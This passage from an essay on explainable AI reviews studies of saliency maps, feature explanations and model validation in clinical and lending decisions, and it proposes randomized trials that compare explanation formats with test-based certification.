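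The result still counts against heatmaps as a safeguard. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these heatmaps were obvious, because the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. Yet the students who saw Ribeiro and colleagues' husky explanations did much better at noticing the snow. They had taken a machine-learning course, and the researchers asked them whether to trust the classifier. The clinicians had to catch the bias while diagnosing a patient, which meant recognising that the highlighted bones were irrelevant to pneumonia and then deciding to disregard the prediction.

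Jabbour and colleagues used a web survey, so clinicians might behave differently on a ward. They also tested only one way of describing what the model used, a coloured ribcage, which did not work. A written statement such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked.

### Other medical studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not significant. In another, 118 people without medical training preferred counterfactual explanations to two kinds of highlighting, including LIME, and understood them better. That study does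 not show that counterfactuals improve doctors' diagnoses.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the experiment closest to the dispute over testing. In it, 121 people received advice from an AI system along with either its performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or similar examples. Participants correctly identified about 60 to 62% of the patients who had strep throat, whichever of these they saw. With a standard clinical rule instead of the AI, they identified about 10%.

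The two kinds of explanation did no better than performance figures at helping people detect the illness, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The title's claim about explainable decision support is true, but the improvement over the clinical rule did not require explaining the features.

Most studies with clinicians are even smaller. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of systems that help clinicians decide and found that samples typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence in their diagnoses, but they often took more mental effort, and many didn't fit the way clinicians reason. A sample of 25 is enough to show that a display confuses people, but it could easily miss changes of a few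 percentage points like those in the study of 457.

Researchers seldom test explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included some kind of human study. They may have missed some studies because they first narrowed the collection to 253 papers with words that suggested human involvement. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a higher share, 11%, but looked only at recent papers from three leading conferences.

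### Experiments that changed the features

Most of these experiments add or remove an explanation, but few test how changing the features in it affects users. A bank would need to know that before replacing technically important features with ones that are meaningful to users.

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) compared features chosen by people and by models. They divided 300 photographs into segments and collected about 7,000 task responses from 377 online workers. In the first task, workers were told what object a photograph showed and picked the segments that mattered for recognising it. SHAP ranked the segments for each of several neural networks. In the second task, workers saw the segments one at a time, in the order ranked by people or by a network, and guessed the object. A ranking was better if workers needed fewer segments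 to recognise the object.

People's rankings weren't always better. For a photograph of women in kimonos, people chose the kimonos, while the networks also chose faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues report that some models outperformed people "in 25% more images", partly because people neglected useful context. Two of the networks tended to pick segments that helped people recognise objects quickly.

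Perhaps people chose badly because they already knew the answer. If you know that a picture shows a kimono, the fabric seems enough to identify it. Someone who sees only a patch of patterned cloth may need a hand or a face to tell it from a curtain. A bank could have the same problem if it asked its own staff which features would make sense to applicants.

The experiment tested whether people could recognise objects, not whether they could judge a model's advice. It still shows that the features people consider meaningful are not always the ones that help them most. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the number of features, and Warren and colleagues compared categories with continuous quantities. None of these experiments compared an explanation in the model's own features with a translation into terms users know, for the same model and predictions.

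### The case for testing instead

If explanations rarely improve decisions, a hospital might do better to spend its money finding out where its model fails. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make this argument in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heatmap doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area, so doctors tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The explanation can also be wrong, so doctors have to check it as well as the model's prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating models on varied groups of patients instead, and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors.

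Afroogh and colleagues, a group of almost 50 that includes Ghassemi, extend the argument beyond medicine. They want qualified experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and to certify the system for use. End users would then rely on it as patients rely on a doctor's prescription. Nobody fully understands how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, but doctors have used it safely for decades because clinical trials showed that it is effective.

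They also doubt that an accurate explanation would help much. A radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram needs to decide whether to order a biopsy, but a good saliency map only highlights the lesion she has already seen.

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment strongly supports testing. A validation team that compared the biased model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for patients over and under 80, would very probably have found the problem before any clinician saw a heatmap. Jabbour recommends careful validation before hospitals use a model. This argument resembles Krishnan's, that people should pursue goals like fairness directly, but adds that a validation team should do the checking.

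The comparison with drugs is less convincing in two respects. First, a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but developers often test a model only on old records. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed such a test. An equivalent trial would randomly assign wards to use the model or not and then compare deaths. Second, a pill's ingredients stay the same, whereas a bank may retrain its model every few months and its applicants change too, so each certificate would need an expiry date.

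Testing also needs outcomes to compare with the predictions. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had pneumonia, but the bank never learns whether Ines would have repaid the loan it refused her. To test its refusals properly, the bank would have to lend to some applicants the model rejects, which few banks would do willingly.

Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that testers need to include the people who will use a model, rather than certify the model by itself. Even an accurate model can lead to poor decisions if clinicians ignore its good advice and follow its bad advice.

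### Must an explanation people understand be false?

Afroogh and colleagues don't think better explanations would solve the problem, because they see a paradox in explaining complex models to end users. A faithful explanation of a large network has to follow the calculation through its layers, which is too much for anyone to take in. An explanation short enough to understand is unfaithful, because it leaves out most of that calculation or describes something else.

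There is clearly something to this, and Ribeiro and colleagues conceded as much about LIME.

But part of the paradox comes from how Afroogh and colleagues define their terms. They describe a post-hoc explanation as a second, approximate model or a set of importance measures. If an explanation matched the original model completely, they say, the model would no longer be a black box. By that definition, every explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They also treat incompleteness and unfaithfulness together, although a short statement can omit a lot without saying anything false.

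Suppose Ines's bank uses a large neural network instead of its three-feature model. The bank reruns her application with a card balance of $2,600, and the network approves her. The bank can now tell her, "You would have got the loan with a balance of $2,600." That statement is easy to understand and exactly true of the network, and the bank doesn't need a second model to produce it. It doesn't describe how the network works, but Ines didn't ask about that.

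The philosopher Will Fleisher gives a more general reply in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He compares post-hoc explanations to the idealised models that scientists use. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they had no size and didn't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law still helps people understand how pressure changes with temperature, because molecular size and attraction hardly matter at ordinary pressures. Likewise, a simple model of a network could be wrong about the network's layers but right about which patches of a photograph its output depends on.

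Fleisher's reply shows that simplification doesn't have to mislead, but not that any particular explanation is a good simplification. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails when a gas is close to becoming liquid, but someone who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how different a case can be from her own before the explanation stops working. Somebody has to establish that by experiment, so Fleisher's defence needs some of the testing that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, applied to explanations as well as to models.

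### What a certificate can't tell an applicant

A test result describes how a model performs across a group. Suppose independent examiners certify that the bank's model is right for 90% of applicants like Ines. She still doesn't know whether she is in the other 10%, or whether the bank entered her balance correctly.

To contest the refusal, she needs figures she can check against her own records. She needs them whether or not explanations make loan officers more accurate, and none of the experiments above measured this need. Her legal right to reasons exists partly to help her contest a refusal.

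A patient who suffers a side effect doesn't have to work out the drug's chemistry, because a doctor can examine her and change the prescription. Ines could get similar help if the bank had to let an independent reviewer inspect her file and rerun the model. Afroogh and colleagues favour relying on experts in this way. It would suit people who don't want to read an explanation, but the reviewer would still need one. Ines would also need a reason to ask for a review, and she wouldn't get one from a letter that says only "our model is certified".

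Certification and explanations for applicants can therefore coexist. The conflict is over what to show professionals as they decide, when an explanation takes time to read and may make bad advice more persuasive.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller reached a similar conclusion about recommendations in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that a system that gives an answer and then explains it makes people judge the explanation when they should be thinking about the problem. He proposes "evaluative AI", which provides evidence for and against the options a person is considering and doesn't have to recommend one.

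A clinician with a breathless patient might suspect pneumonia. The system would list the findings for and against pneumonia, and do the same for heart failure if she asked. She might notice that no lung findings support pneumonia. The child-welfare screeners already worked in much the same way.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that people who received evidence for and against different answers made more accurate decisions, and relied less on wrong advice, than people who received a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to disregard the system when it was right. This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, though it needs to be repeated with professionals in their own work.

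The proposal has the same difficulty with features, since each piece of evidence has to come from something the system has learned. If the system listed a suppressor variable as evidence for pneumonia, it could mislead the clinician just as a SHAP score could. Unnamed pixel patterns would be no easier to weigh than a heatmap. The clinician would also need more time, and if she were in a hurry, she might look up only the diagnosis she already favours.

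### A trial that could decide between them

A trial could compare the proposals with the same model and the same patients. It would randomly assign doctors to six groups, who would see different displays before making a diagnosis:

| Group | What the doctor sees |
| --- | --- |
| Advice only | The model's diagnosis |
| Test results | The diagnosis, and how often the model is wrong for patients like this one |
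| Model's features | The diagnosis, and a faithful explanation in the features the model used |
| Translated features | The diagnosis, and the same explanation in clinical terms |
| Shuffled explanation | The diagnosis, and reasons that don't match the model |
| Evidence | Findings for and against each possible diagnosis, with no recommendation |

Comparing the model's features with their translation would answer the question that earlier experiments left open. The shuffled explanations are a placebo, an idea used in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which mixed up the features and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If shuffled explanations helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than the explanations' content.

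For a test to measure overreliance, the model must also be wrong often enough. Each patient's case should come with correct advice for some doctors and incorrect advice for others. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes an experiment with 18 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations, but each X-ray came with either correct advice for everyone or incorrect advice for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a difficult X-ray.

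The model's errors should include some that its test results would reveal, such as poor performance on patients over 80, and some that nobody had tested for, such as an error caused by a mark on a single X-ray. Test results will probably help most with the first kind. Explanations are most likely to help with the second, because they describe the case in front of the doctor.

Suppose doctors follow 40% of wrong advice when it comes without an explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. By a standard calculation, they need about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group. At six such cases per doctor, that means about 60 doctors per group, or 360 in all. They would actually need somewhat more, because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. This is many more than the usual 25, but fewer than Jabbour and colleagues recruited.

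If doctors shown test results caught as many tested and untested errors as doctors shown explanations, hospitals would have a good reason to stop showing explanations. If explanations helped only when translated into terms doctors understand, the problem would be the model's features rather than explanation itself. Real explanations would have to help doctors catch untested errors without making them reject more good advice, since a doctor can also avoid overreliance by distrusting everything the model recommends.

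Applicants need a separate trial because they don't make the decision. Researchers could give volunteers invented loan files, half of them with one wrong figure, and send out refusal letters. Some letters would report the model's certified error rate, and others would list the figures that most affected the decision. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group found the mistake. Fewer people would almost certainly find it from the error rate, because those letters give no figure from the file for an applicant to check.
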